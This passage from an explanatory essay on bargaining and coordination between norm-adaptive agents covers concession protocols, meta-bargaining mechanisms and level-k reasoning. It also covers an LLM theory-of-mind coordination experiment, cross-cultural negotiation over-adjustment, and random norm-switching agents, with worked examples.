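The unclaimed gain can also go to a third party. In the earlier example, the agents estimated an item's value differently, so the seller's agent wanted $70 and the buyer's agent wanted to pay $50. If each adopts the other's estimate, the seller's agent asks $50 and the buyer's agent bids $70. A market that sets the price at the midpoint would charge $60 and split the $20 difference between the two sides. A broker who buys at the asking price and sells at the bid would keep the full $20.

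### When the agents exchange offers

A claim covers only one agent's share, while an offer can divide the whole 100. After both agents have switched norms, agent 1 offers (40, 60) and agent 2 offers (60, 40). Each offers its partner 20 more than the partner claims. Either offer would allocate the whole gain, but the agents need a rule to choose between them.

Taking turns is one such rule. In the alternating offers game, which Kıbrıs also describes, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it, and they swap roles after a rejection. If agent 1 goes first, it proposes (40, 60), and agent 2, which would have settled for 40, accepts 60. They waste nothing, but agent 2 gets all of the extra 20 because agent 1 went first. Going first is an advantage between equally patient players who care only about their own payoffs, but accommodation makes it a disadvantage.

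If the agents make offers at the same time, they can use the monotonic concession protocol. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) proposed it for software agents in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, and Endriss (2006) restates the rules in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*. In each round, both agents propose a deal. From the second round on, each must either repeat its last proposal or concede by making one its partner likes better. If neither concedes, the negotiation fails. They reach agreement when at least one agent likes its partner's proposal at least as much as its own. If both do, Zlotkin and Rosenschein choose the proposal with the higher product of payoffs, and toss a coin if the products are equal.

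The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. For that, both papers turn to a strategy devised by the economist Frederik Zeuthen, in which each agent calculates how willing it is to risk a breakdown:

risk = (payoff from own proposal − payoff from partner's proposal) / payoff from own proposal.

The agent with the lower risk figure has more to lose and makes the next concession, which is just large enough that its partner must make the one after. If the figures are equal, both concede. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the agents' payoffs, A agent 1's proposal and B agent 2's. Agent 1's risk is no higher than agent 2's when *u*₁(B)/*u*₁(A) ≥ *u*₂(A)/*u*₂(B), which multiplies out to *u*₁(B)*u*₂(B) ≥ *u*₁(A)*u*₂(A). The agent whose proposal has the lower product of payoffs therefore concedes, and two agents that follow the strategy end at the deal with the highest product available. They are in effect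 using the Nash welfare function, even if neither regards it as its norm.

In the running example, the players have equal risk. Player 1 proposes the contract that gives (4, 1), so its risk is (4 − 2)/4 = ½. Player 2 proposes the one that gives (2, 2), so its risk is (2 − 1)/2 = ½. Both concede, and since there are only two contracts, they swap proposals. In the repeated matching game this swap gave them nothing, but under the protocol it counts as agreement because each player now prefers its partner's proposal to its own. The products of the payoffs are equal, so a coin flip is used to choose between the contracts, and the players average (3, 1.5).

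With finer divisions, the agents need not pass each other. Suppose two agents dividing 100 open with (60, 40) and (40, 60) and can move in steps of one unit. Both have a risk of ⅓. If the first moves to (59, 41), the product of its offer rises from 2,400 to 2,419, which is enough to oblige its partner to respond. Each concedes one unit per step, so they remain tied and meet at (50, 50) after ten steps. They never reach a double concession because each concedes as little as it can.

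### Why an agent might refuse the last concession

Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate the tie with two postmen, each carrying a letter to the same address. One trip is enough to deliver both letters, so the only two efficient deals are that A delivers both or that B does. Each first proposes that the other go. Because their risks are equal, both concede, and each then offers to make the trip. A coin toss decides who goes. If B had stuck to its first proposal, A would certainly have gone.

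The coin toss prevents waste but gives each agent a reason to hold out. In the division of 100, an agent that expects its partner to concede can get 60 by standing firm, but only 50 on average by conceding. If both stand firm, they get nothing. This is the game of Chicken. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have the agents randomise in the last step, with probabilities chosen so that neither agent can gain by changing its own probabilities.

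With these payoffs, let *q* be the chance that the partner concedes. Conceding is worth 50*q* + 40(1 − *q*) and standing firm is worth 60*q*, so the two are equal at *q* = 0.8. In the equilibrium where each agent concedes with probability 0.8, both still concede 64 percent of the time, both stand firm 4 percent of the time, and each averages 48 instead of 50. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this the only equilibrium, but Chicken has two others, in which one agent always concedes and the other never does.

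For the postmen, the same calculation gives a much worse result. The postman who concedes walks as far as he would have alone, so he gains nothing by agreeing. The probability of conceding falls to zero, and both postmen make the trip. Endriss describes the general problem as a choice between efficiency and stability. Agents that always concede when tied never waste anything, but a partner can exploit them. Agents that protect themselves against this will sometimes fail to agree.

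The game theorist John Harsanyi's classic argument for Zeuthen's strategy ignores double concessions. As Endriss points out, Harsanyi assumes that an agent that accepts its partner's proposal will certainly get it, although the partner may be accepting the agent's own proposal at the same moment. On that assumption, an agent choosing between a sure 40 and a chance of 60 should concede if it thinks its partner will stand firm with a probability of at least ⅓. If the agent allows for the possibility that both concede and a coin toss settles the outcome, the threshold falls to ⅕. The correction makes each agent readier to concede, but it doesn't change which agent has to, because it preserves the order of their risks.

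Zlotkin and Rosenschein also found a less wasteful solution for the postmen, which is to let agents propose lotteries from the start. A postman can then offer to carry both letters with probability 0.3, say, instead of conceding all the way from never to always. When lotteries are allowed, agents using Zeuthen's strategy agree on a deal that benefits both equally, and neither can gain by abandoning the strategy.

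Endriss describes an even simpler procedure, the one-step protocol. Each agent makes one proposal, and the proposal with the higher Nash product wins, with a coin toss for ties. Agents that have swapped norms would again toss a coin between (40, 60) and (60, 40). Each agent's best strategy is to propose its favourite among the deals with the highest product, so here both would propose (50, 50). But a convinced utilitarian or egalitarian may object to choosing between proposals by their Nash product.

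Three or more parties can even disagree about what counts as a concession. Endriss compares seven definitions, including ones that require a concession to raise the sum of the other parties' payoffs, the lowest of them, or their product. These three are equivalent when there is only one other party. If a concession only has to benefit at least one of the others, an agent can switch back and forth between two proposals forever, conceding to a different partner each time.

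### When the agents submit fairness rules

In meta-bargaining, each party submits a bargaining solution, a rule that selects an outcome in any bargaining problem, and a mechanism combines the two solutions. The idea goes back to *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986). Kıbrıs describes van Damme's mechanism as follows.

1. Apply each party's rule to the problem.
2. If the rules select the same outcome, adopt it.
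3. If they conflict, remove every outcome that gives a party more than its own rule asked for.
4. Apply both rules to what remains, and repeat.

Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff the country will charge on EU goods while it joins. In one version, a tariff *t* between 0 and 1 gives the EU a payoff of 1 − *t* and the candidate √*t*, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Under the Nash solution, the tariff is one third, and the EU gets 0.667 and the candidate 0.577. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the tariff is about 0.38, and each gets 0.618. The EU does better under the Nash rule, so suppose it submits that rule and the candidate submits Kalai–Smorodinsky.

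| Round | EU's rule selects | Candidate's rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.618, 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.644, 0.597 |
| 3 | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.656, 0.587 |
| Limit | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.667, 0.577 |

The Nash rule selects the same outcome after each cut because the cuts remove only options it would not have selected. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on the most each side could get. After the first cut, that maximum is 0.667 for the EU but only 0.618 for the candidate, so the rule gives the candidate less. The next cut lowers the candidate's maximum again. Van Damme showed that for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to submit the Nash solution.

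If both parties accommodate, the EU submits the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives the EU 0.618, and the candidate submits the Nash rule, which gives the candidate 0.577. Both claims can be met with some of the gain left over. But the rules still select different outcomes, so the mechanism removes every outcome that gives either party more than it claimed. The best remaining outcome for both parties is (0.618, 0.577), so both rules select it and the process stops.

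| | Candidate keeps Kalai–Smorodinsky | Candidate adopts Nash |
|---|---|---|
| EU keeps Nash | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.667, 0.577 |
| EU adopts Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.618, 0.577 |

Here both parties can insist without wasting anything, and they lose part of the gain only if both give way. The mechanism gives each party no more than it claimed, which curbs greed but wastes part of the gain when both claim too little. In *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1999) observes that the mechanism is not Pareto-optimal, and the double concession is an example. She proposes a modified mechanism that leads to the same conclusions as the original and has further desirable properties. The flaw causes no loss in van Damme's equilibrium, where both sides submit the same rule, but norm-adaptive agents are not guaranteed to be in equilibrium.

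Van Damme's mechanism can also fail to reconcile rules outside the class he considers. In the running example, the utilitarian rule assigns 4 to player 1 and the egalitarian rule assigns 2 to player 2. Neither player could get more than these amounts, so the mechanism removes nothing and the two rules conflict in the same way every round. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a different procedure that accepts any bargaining solution and any number of players, and it also supports the Nash solution.

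Another approach is to treat the lower claims as a starting point. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) improves the disagreement outcome at each stage, so that the process approaches the Pareto frontier. In the division of 100, both norms give each agent at least 40, so (40, 40) could serve as the new disagreement outcome, leaving 20 units to divide. If the agents' norms divide these in the same 60 to 40 proportions, both norms give each agent at least 8 more, which leaves 4 units, then 0.8, and so on towards (50, 50). It makes no difference whether the agents have swapped norms, because the lower of two numbers is the same whoever submits them. The double concession is then harmless, since the agents keep dividing what is left. They could also renegotiate a wasteful deal later, if both notice the waste.

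In *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (1995), Peris, Subiza and Marco likewise look for a compromise between two notions of a just outcome. Their later Unanimous-Concession mechanism appears in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (2012) and a 2020 journal article. They show that when the agents hold "dual egalitarian criteria", the mechanism produces the Nash solution, which reflects a third fairness principle.

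The parties still have to agree on a mechanism, and that choice can favour one norm over another. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies both van Damme's mechanism and a rival one by Chun to remove undesirable properties. It also offers a variant of Chun's mechanism in which the egalitarian solution is the only one that is always an equilibrium. An egalitarian would therefore have reason to prefer this variant, and a supporter of the Nash solution to prefer van Damme's mechanism.

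### Altruists who each want to take less

Most of these procedures assume that an agent adopts its partner's norm as a limit on its own claims. Under that assumption, when agent 1 offers (40, 60) and agent 2 offers (60, 40), the monotonic concession protocol can reasonably treat both offers as acceptable, because each agent would receive more than it asked for. But if agent 1 has come to believe that (40, 60) is the right division, it may object to receiving 60, and agent 2 may object to receiving 60 for the same reason.

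Economists who study altruism know a similar problem. Bergstrom (1989), in *Love and Spaghetti, the Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, sets a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love each other and also love spaghetti. To see how such a couple could disagree, suppose they share 100 grams, and each scores a division as (1 − *w*) times the square root of their own share plus *w* times the square root of the other's. Here *w* is the weight each gives to the other person, and the square roots mean that each extra gram adds less than the one before.

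| Weight on the other person | Amount each wants for themselves | Total of the two claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.45 | about 60 | about 120 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.55 | about 40 | about 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If each person fully adopts the other's preferences, *w* becomes 1 − *w*, and the conflict changes direction without getting smaller. A couple at 0.45, who each wanted 60 grams, move to 0.55, where each wants the other to have 60. Two completely selfish people would each insist that the other take all the food. If each moved only halfway, both would reach 0.5 and want the same division.

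Talking beforehand doesn't necessarily help. *The Gift of the Magi*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, discusses the O. Henry story in which Della sells her hair to buy a chain for Jim's watch while Jim sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Each sale makes the other's gift useless, so the couple lose more than two agents who leave 20 units out of 100 unclaimed. The essay suggests that if they had discussed their plans, each would have insisted on being the one to make the sacrifice, and they would have had the same conflict in conversation. It also argues that the gifts were not a failure because the gestures deepened their love, a benefit that two firms would not get if their negotiating agents both gave way.

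When agents care about each other's satisfaction, and not just each other's share, the equations for their utilities can also have no solution or more than one. *Games of Love and Hate* gives an example in which each person's utility equals 1 plus the other's. Substituting one equation into the other gives *u* = 2 + *u*, which has no solution. In another example, each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so either both utilities are 0 or both are 1. Two people who love each other in this way could both be happy or both be unhappy, and their preferences alone don't determine which.

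## Misjudging whether the partner will also adapt

The swap and the double concession both happen because each agent works out its best reply assuming its partner won't change, but the partner changes at the same time.

An agent could allow for this by expecting its partner to adapt. If player 2 thinks player 1 is about to move to S, it should keep S. But player 1 may expect player 2 to move to B and so keep B, in which case neither switches. An agent therefore needs to know more than that its partner can adapt. It has to predict whether the partner will adapt this time, which depends on what the partner predicts about the agent.

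### Levels of anticipation

Game theorists describe such chains of prediction with level-*k* reasoning. As the economist Vincent Crawford explains in *Modeling Strategic Communication* (2017), a level-0 player acts naively, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Level-0 players are rare or absent in experiments and exist mainly in the minds of level-1 players. Most people seem to reason at levels 1 to 3.

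When players can't talk, most of the evidence fits a level-0 player who picks at random. In the running example, a level-1 player 1 therefore expects 2 from choosing B (half of 4) and 1 from choosing S, so it chooses B. A level-1 player 2 expects 0.5 from B and 1 from S, so it chooses S. Both level-1 players thus choose their own favourite, and the choices of higher-level players follow from this.

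| Level | Expects its partner to | Player 1 chooses | Player 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick at random | B | S |
| 2 | Insist | S | B |
| 3 | Yield | B | S |
| 4 | Insist | S | B |

Two level-1 players get nothing because both insist, and two level-2 players get nothing because both yield, which is the swap. A level-1 player and a level-2 player match on the contract the level-1 player prefers. Thinking further ahead doesn't help in itself. A level-3 player insists, as a level-1 player does, so the two fail to match. In this game, players match only if one's level is odd and the other's is even.

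The player who yields may be the better forecaster. A level-2 player facing a level-1 player correctly predicts its partner's choice and then concedes to it. When the level-2 player is player 1, both players get 2, which is the most the less sophisticated partner can get. Crawford compares such a level-2 player to a Stackelberg follower, a firm that takes its rival's decision as given and chooses its best response.

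Suppose a share *v* of the people on each side insist and the rest yield. A randomly drawn pair then matches with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). If two thirds insist, the probability is 4/9, the same as in the game's mixed equilibrium. If half insist, it is 1/2, the highest possible with any mixture of levels.

Crawford reports that in experiments with games of this kind, first-time players choose each option about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts, but coordinate slightly more often than it predicts. Daniel Kahneman said of such results that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." In Crawford's explanation, people differ in how far ahead they think, and those who think further often predict the others correctly and accommodate them. He applies this model to first encounters. When players can learn from clear precedents, almost all settle on some equilibrium.

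### Why some pairs alternate and others freeze

Agents that meet repeatedly can base their predictions on their partner's last action. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think, and its order is the number of steps in that reasoning.

In their game, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each gets 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they are the same. They play 15 rounds, so an agent can score at most 75. Renaming one player's options turns this into the game with two contracts, in the case where both contracts give both players the same payoff. The agents couldn't communicate. Pairs that coordinate tend to stay coordinated, and random first choices would succeed about half the time, so Mu and colleagues started every run from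 a failure. They ran each pairing 30 times with one model, Llama 3.3 70B, at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its output nearly deterministic.

They built agents that reason at a fixed order. Suppose both agents have just chosen A.

| Agent | Expects its partner to | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Repeat its last choice | Switches to B |
| First-order | Switch, as a zero-order agent would | Stays at A |
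| Second-order | Stay, as a first-order agent would | Switches to B |

The zero-order agent treats its partner as part of the environment, so it corresponds to an agent that copies its partner's last norm. The first-order agent corresponds to the one that waits for its partner to move. Mu and colleagues gave the agents either the partner's last choice or a running count of all the partner's choices.

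| Pair | What happens | Score, last choice only | Score, running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order and zero-order | Both switch | 0 | 11.67 |
| Zero-order and second-order | Both switch | 0 | 16.00 or 22.00, depending on seat |
| Second-order and second-order | Both switch | 0 | 12.33 |
| First-order and first-order | Both stay | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-order and first-order | One switches | 75 | 75 |
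| First-order and second-order | One switches | 75 | 75 |

After a failure, two first-order agents both keep their choices because each expects the other to change, so they fail again in the next round for the same reason. Pairs made up of zero-order and second-order agents switch between A and B at the same time, because each expects the other to keep its choice.

The running count matters only for pairs that alternate. Over time, A and B appear about equally often in each agent's record, so the model does not clearly favour either one. The slight randomness in its output is then sometimes enough to make the two choices differ. Two first-order agents never reach this balance. If the partner has chosen A in every round, the record only becomes more one-sided, and each agent becomes more certain of a prediction that has been wrong every time. A frozen pair can therefore be harder to correct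 than an alternating one, even though its behaviour looks more stable.

### An agent that learns how its partner reasons

Since a pair succeeds when their orders of reasoning are one apart, Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's order and adjusts to it. The agent considers three hypotheses, that the partner is a zero-, first- or second-order reasoner. Each round, it predicts the partner's action under each hypothesis and chooses its own action to fit one of those predictions. It then sees what the partner did and revises its confidence in each hypothesis.

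One version of the agent chooses which hypothesis to rely on using Follow-the-Leader, an algorithm that always picks the hypothesis with the fewest wrong predictions so far. This agent scored 75 with zero-order and second-order partners and 70 with first-order ones, a difference of one round. It behaves as if it starts by assuming a zero-order partner, so it waits. A first-order partner waits too, and after that one failure the agent drops the assumption.

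It scored 0 when paired with a copy of itself. The table shows the rule applied by hand in the setting where agents see only the last choice, with ties going to the lowest order.

| Round | Wrong predictions so far (zero-, first-, second-order) | Each copy assumes its partner is | Each copy | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Zero-order | Stays | A, A |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | First-order | Switches | B, B |
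| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Zero-order | Stays | B, B |
| 4 | 2, 1, 2 | First-order | Switches | A, A |

After round 1, each copy correctly observes that its partner stayed, infers that the partner is a first-order reasoner, and switches to suit it. Since both copies do this, both switch, and after round 2 both correct themselves again. The agent no longer treats its partner's choice as fixed, but it makes the same mistake about its partner's way of reasoning, because none of its three hypotheses describes a partner that is also estimating orders. The two copies hold mirrored records and follow the same deterministic rule, so they always stay or switch together.

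Follow-the-Leader's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single hypothesis. In a stable setting, this regret is mathematically guaranteed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The guarantee doesn't apply here because the setting changes every time the agent does. After 14 rounds of the pattern in the table, each hypothesis has been wrong seven times, but the agent has been wrong all 14 times because it always relies on the hypothesis that is about to fail.

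The other version uses Hedge, an algorithm that picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its weight. All three weights start at 1, and each wrong prediction multiplies a hypothesis's weight by about 0.37, so a hypothesis with a bad record is unlikely to be picked but never ruled out. Paired with a copy of itself, this agent scored 68.17 when it saw only the last choice and 64.33 when it saw the running count. With partners of a fixed order it averaged between 70 and 73.33, so randomising lowered its score by less than 3 points compared with Follow-the-Leader.

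These scores follow from the algorithm's arithmetic. In the first round, two of the three hypotheses predict that the partner will switch, so each copy stays with probability ⅔ and switches with probability ⅓. The probability that exactly one switches is 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9. Once their choices differ, all three hypotheses predict that the partner will stay, so the copies remain coordinated. Tracking the weights through the later rounds gives an average of about 1.3 failed rounds, or a score of 68.6, close to the 68.17 that Mu and colleagues measured.

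They attribute Hedge's success to exploration, which helps it adjust to a changing partner. The same arithmetic suggests that learning contributes nothing when two copies meet. A pair that never updated its starting probabilities would fail 1.25 times on average, slightly less often than the pair that learns. The copies coordinate because they draw their actions separately and soon draw different ones, not because either works out how the other reasons. Learning does help with a fixed partner. An agent that never changed its two-thirds chance of staying would fail twice on average with a first-order partner, compared with about once for Hedge.

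### Larger tasks and weaker effects

Mu and colleagues repeated the tests in two navigation tasks and a cooking game. In the navigation tasks, two agents cross a small grid to reach separate goals and can't enter the same square or swap places. The narrower grid forces one agent to step away from its goal to let the other pass. The cooking game is a version of Overcooked, a standard test of teamwork, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. The kitchen was fully symmetric to make coordination harder. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, with failures counted as the maximum, so lower is better.

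| Pairing | Wide grid (maximum 30) | Narrow grid (maximum 30) | Overcooked (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orders, not one apart | 23.4 to 30 | 29.9 to 30 | 83.5 to 100 |
| Fixed orders, one apart | 5.9 to 6.1 | 7.1 to 8.1 | 43.8 to 51 |
| Follow-the-Leader with fixed orders | 5.9 to 7.8 | 7 to 10.5 | 43.5 to 52.2 |
| Follow-the-Leader with its copy | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Hedge with fixed orders | 6 to 8.2 | 8.1 to 10.1 | 46 to 57.6 |
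| Hedge with its copy | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

On the grids, two copies of the Follow-the-Leader agent got in each other's way for most of the available time, but in Overcooked they did about as well as any other pair. Mu and colleagues note that the cooking game has more possible actions and is harder to play well, so the agents' choices are less uniform. Two cooks who stand in different places or carry different things are no longer in identical situations, and one difference is probably enough for them to reach different conclusions about each other. Agents with incompatible fixed orders don't benefit from these differences, because they never revise their conclusions.

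In the cooking game, the adaptive agent learned nothing about its partner's order during the first four steps, because nothing the cooks did required coordination. At step five, both headed for the pot. A zero-order partner walked into the conflict, while a first-order partner predicted the adaptive agent's move and held back. At step six, the adaptive agent gave way to the zero-order partner but continued towards the pot when its partner was first-order. Bargaining agents may have the same difficulty, since they can't tell how a partner handles a clash of norms until one occurs.

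The team also paired the adaptive agents with two partners that weren't language models, a simple planner and an agent trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The adaptive agents mostly classified both as zero-order. Zero-order and second-order agents often act alike, so they were sometimes hard to tell apart, but confusing them does little harm when the best reply to both is the same. Averaged over different partners, the adaptive agents finished in 48.05 steps with Follow-the-Leader and 49.16 with Hedge. The reinforcement learning agent took 49.09, so estimating orders gave almost no advantage over a conventional trained agent in that test.

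Mismatched orders mattered less when the agents had three options instead of two. Different choices still earned 5 points, so two of the three options now worked against any choice by the partner. Incompatible pairs scored between 35.33 and 66, up from between 0 and 22 with two options. Compatible pairs' scores fell to between 46.5 and 74. Two agents choosing at random would average 50, so knowing how the partner reasons helped much less. Mu and colleagues also raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 in this test, which made the model's choices far more random, so the results don't separate the effects of the extra option and the added randomness.

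These experiments are the most direct evidence that two language-model agents can fail to coordinate because both adapt, but they have limits as evidence about bargaining. They used one language model, which newer ones have since overtaken, and the software around it imposed the order of reasoning. They therefore show what happens when agents reason at a given depth, not how deeply agents reason when left to themselves. Both agents also got 5 points whichever of them switched, so they had no fairness norms to disagree about and nothing to gain by waiting for the other to switch. In the running example, a zero-order agent paired with a first-order one would also match, but the zero-order agent would yield, so Player 1 would get 4 as the first-order agent and 2 as the zero-order one.

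### What talking first can settle

An obvious way to find out whether a partner will adapt is to ask. Crawford considers players who say where they intend to go before they choose. Their messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. If only one player speaks, it names the place it prefers and the other goes there too. If both speak, they do better than they would in silence but still sometimes go to different places.

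Suppose, as Crawford does, that a level-0 player states its intention truthfully and ignores what it hears. A level-1 player believes its partner and chooses the contract its partner named. It expects its partner to ignore what it says, so suppose it names a contract at random. A level-2 player expects its partner to believe it, so it names its favourite contract and chooses it.

- If a level-1 player meets a level-2 player, they match on the level-2 player's favourite.
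- If two level-2 players meet, both insist and they miss.
- If two level-1 players meet, they match when they happen to name the same contract. When they name different ones, each goes to the contract the other named.

In the last case, the players swap again, this time because they talked. Each sincerely accommodates what the other said without expecting the other to do the same. If half the players are at each level, pairs match 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without talk. Talk also reverses who yields. Without it, the level-1 player insists and the level-2 player yields.

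More rounds of talk raise the rate of agreement, but in Crawford's analysis it stays below 100 percent however long the players talk. Experiments on such games broadly support this analysis. Players coordinate better when only one of them speaks, and when both do, they coordinate better with several rounds of messages than with one. Crawford suspects that people talking freely do much better than these models predict. In *Let's talk it over* (2017), an article on the same problem, he concludes that the agreements players reach this way do not reflect "a full meeting of the minds." For example, when a level-1 player matches with a level-2 player, one thinks it is responding to a sincere announcement and the other thinks it is leading a follower. They reach the same contract but understand differently how they reached it, which could matter the next time they disagree.

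### Negotiators who over-adjust to each other

People who negotiate across cultures have long been told to do as the Romans do. *Negotiating with "Romans"*, an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that this advice wrongly assumes a Roman will always act like a Roman with a foreigner. It describes an American, "Smith", who visited a French lawyer, "Dupont", in Paris and spoke French, as they had on the phone. When Smith hesitated over a word, Dupont asked in fluent English whether he would prefer English. They could sort this out because one adapted after the other. If each had planned to speak the other's language and insisted on it, they would have swapped languages. The article warns that when both sides adapt on their own initiative, the changes may confuse the negotiation instead of smoothing it.

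Wendi Adair, Masako Taylor and Catherine Tinsley (2009) found signs of this in a survey summarised in the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Culture in Negotiation*. They questioned American professionals who had negotiated with Japanese counterparts, and Japanese professionals who had negotiated with Americans. The participants described how they prepared for talks with people from each culture and how those talks went.

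Participants typically adjusted too far towards the other side's culture. They expected their counterparts to negotiate as they would at home, without adjusting in turn. The two sides ended up mismatched on several points, including how directly they said they would share information. For example, an American might become indirect to suit a Japanese negotiator who has become direct to suit the American. In the gap formula for agents on a scale, the two sides' combined adjustments exceeded the distance between them.

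A survey like this is good evidence of what people expected and how they meant to behave, which is useful because the error in question is a mistaken expectation. It is weaker evidence of what happened in the negotiations. People may misremember a negotiation or describe it in terms of the stereotypes they prepared with, and professionals who pride themselves on cultural sensitivity may overstate how much they adapted. The answers also can't show how much money the over-adjustment cost.

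*Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, an article in the Academy of Management Journal, compared 30 simulated negotiations between Americans and Japanese with 47 between Americans and 18 between Japanese. It reports lower joint gains in the mixed negotiations, but also less understanding of priorities, which could explain the loss without any over-adjustment. Adair and colleagues (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, coded transcripts of American and Japanese managers bargaining. The Americans shared information directly whether their counterparts were American or Japanese, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both sides always over-adjust. The managers in the transcripts and the professionals in the survey were different people in different settings, so over-adjustment may be common in some negotiations and absent in others.

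The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article recommends that negotiators who know enough about each other's cultures coordinate their adjustments by agreeing on how they will negotiate. In 1988, the chief of staff to a French minister met an American visitor to discuss telecommunications policy. They had no interpreter, and each was confident of understanding the other's language but worried about speaking it. They agreed to each speak their own language and talked that way for an hour.

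## Switching at random until the norms match

Two agents that haven't agreed on who will adapt can each decide at random whether to change norms after a mismatch. Eventually one will change while the other stays, and from then on their norms match. The norm-adaptive agents of Stastny and colleagues work this way.

### An agent that redraws its norm

Their algorithm, amTFT(W), extends the variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that they used for agents with fixed norms. Instead of one welfare function, the developer gives the agent a set of permitted ones, W. The agent then works as follows:

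1. It picks a welfare function from W, either at random or in order of preference, and cooperates by it.
2. If its partner does something this function doesn't prescribe, it checks whether the partner is merely following another welfare function.
3. If the partner is, the agent draws again from W and cooperates by whatever it draws.
4. If the partner is not, the agent treats the behaviour as defection and switches for a time to a policy that minimises the partner's reward.

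Before it punishes, the agent checks whether its partner is following a different fairness norm, so it avoids mistaking that norm for cheating. Some fixed-norm agents made this mistake in the coin game. To judge whether the partner defected, the agent compares the rewards from the partner's action with those from the action a cooperative partner would have taken. It sets the length of the punishment by simulating 20 steps ahead.

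If W contains two norms and each is equally likely to be drawn, the agent keeps its current norm after half of the mismatches. If the draw excluded the current norm, the agent would switch after every mismatch, as a copier does.

### How long the agents wait

Suppose two agents follow different norms and only two norms are available. Agent 1 switches with probability *p* and agent 2 with probability *q*. They match in the next round if exactly one of them switches, so

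chance of a match = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

If both have the same switching probability, this becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half.

| Switching probability of each agent | Chance of a match in the next round | Average wait in rounds | Value lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 50.5 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 5.6 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 2.7 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 8% |
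| 0.75 | 37.5% | 2.7 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5.6 | 19% |
| 1 | 0 | No end | 100% |

Agents usually still disagree after a round if they seldom switch, because both keep their norms, or if they nearly always switch, because they trade norms. The last column assumes a discount factor of 0.96, the value Stastny and colleagues used in most of their experiments, so each round counts for 96 percent as much as the one before. With fair coins, agreement comes after *n* rounds with probability (½)ⁿ and is then worth 0.96ⁿ times as much as immediate agreement. Multiplying these and summing over all *n* gives 0.48/(1 − 0.48), or about 0.923, so waiting loses about 8 percent of the value of immediate agreement.

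A fair coin also spares an agent from having to work out how its partner reasons. If *q* is one half, the formula gives one half whatever *p* is, so the agent has an even chance of matching in the next round whether its partner copies, refuses to move or waits for the agent to give in. The more elaborate agents failed because they had to estimate each other's depth of reasoning.

In the running example, each player is equally likely to be the one who switches, so B and S are equally likely to win. Once the players match, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, but the wait reduces these to about 2.77 and 1.38.

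The lottery between the norms is efficient here because the frontier is a straight line. Conley and Chakravorti (2004), in *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, ask whether players who favour different bargaining solutions risk an inefficient outcome by randomising between them. Randomising can be inefficient when the frontier is curved. In the earlier tariff example, a tariff of 0 gave the EU 1 and the candidate country 0, and a tariff of 1 gave the reverse. An even lottery averages 0.5 each, but a tariff of one half would give the EU 0.5 and the candidate about 0.71.

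The formula also holds only if the two draws are independent. Two copies of the same software might start their random-number generators from the same seed and so draw identical numbers. If they use those numbers to decide whether to switch or stay, they always do the same thing and their norms never match. If they instead use them to pick a norm from the same list, both pick the same one and they match at once.

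### More than two norms

If both agents redraw uniformly from *k* norms each round, they match on any given norm with probability 1/*k*², and on some norm with probability 1/*k*. At the same discount factor, they wait an average of four rounds and lose about 14 percent of the value with four norms, and wait ten rounds and lose about 29 percent with ten.

Agents whose sets only partly overlap take longer still to match. If each agent has four permitted norms and they share one, the chance of a match is 1 in 16 per round. A developer who adds a norm that no partner accepts therefore makes the agent more flexible but less likely to reach agreement. Stastny and colleagues suggest that when W is large, the agent should give more weight to the functions its partner is more likely to use.

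A simpler shortcut works if each agent can identify the norm its partner has just followed. After the first mismatch, if both agents accept the two norms they have just used, they can drop the others and each toss a coin to choose between those two. The chance of a match in each later round is then one half, however many norms they started with. If the first choices are also random, the first match comes on average in round 3 − 2/*k*, which for ten norms is 2.8 instead of 10.

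### What the experiments found

Stastny and colleagues paired agents with various sets of permitted welfare functions in the repeated version of the running example. The agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. Otherwise, they performed close to the Pareto frontier, even if only one agent was flexible.

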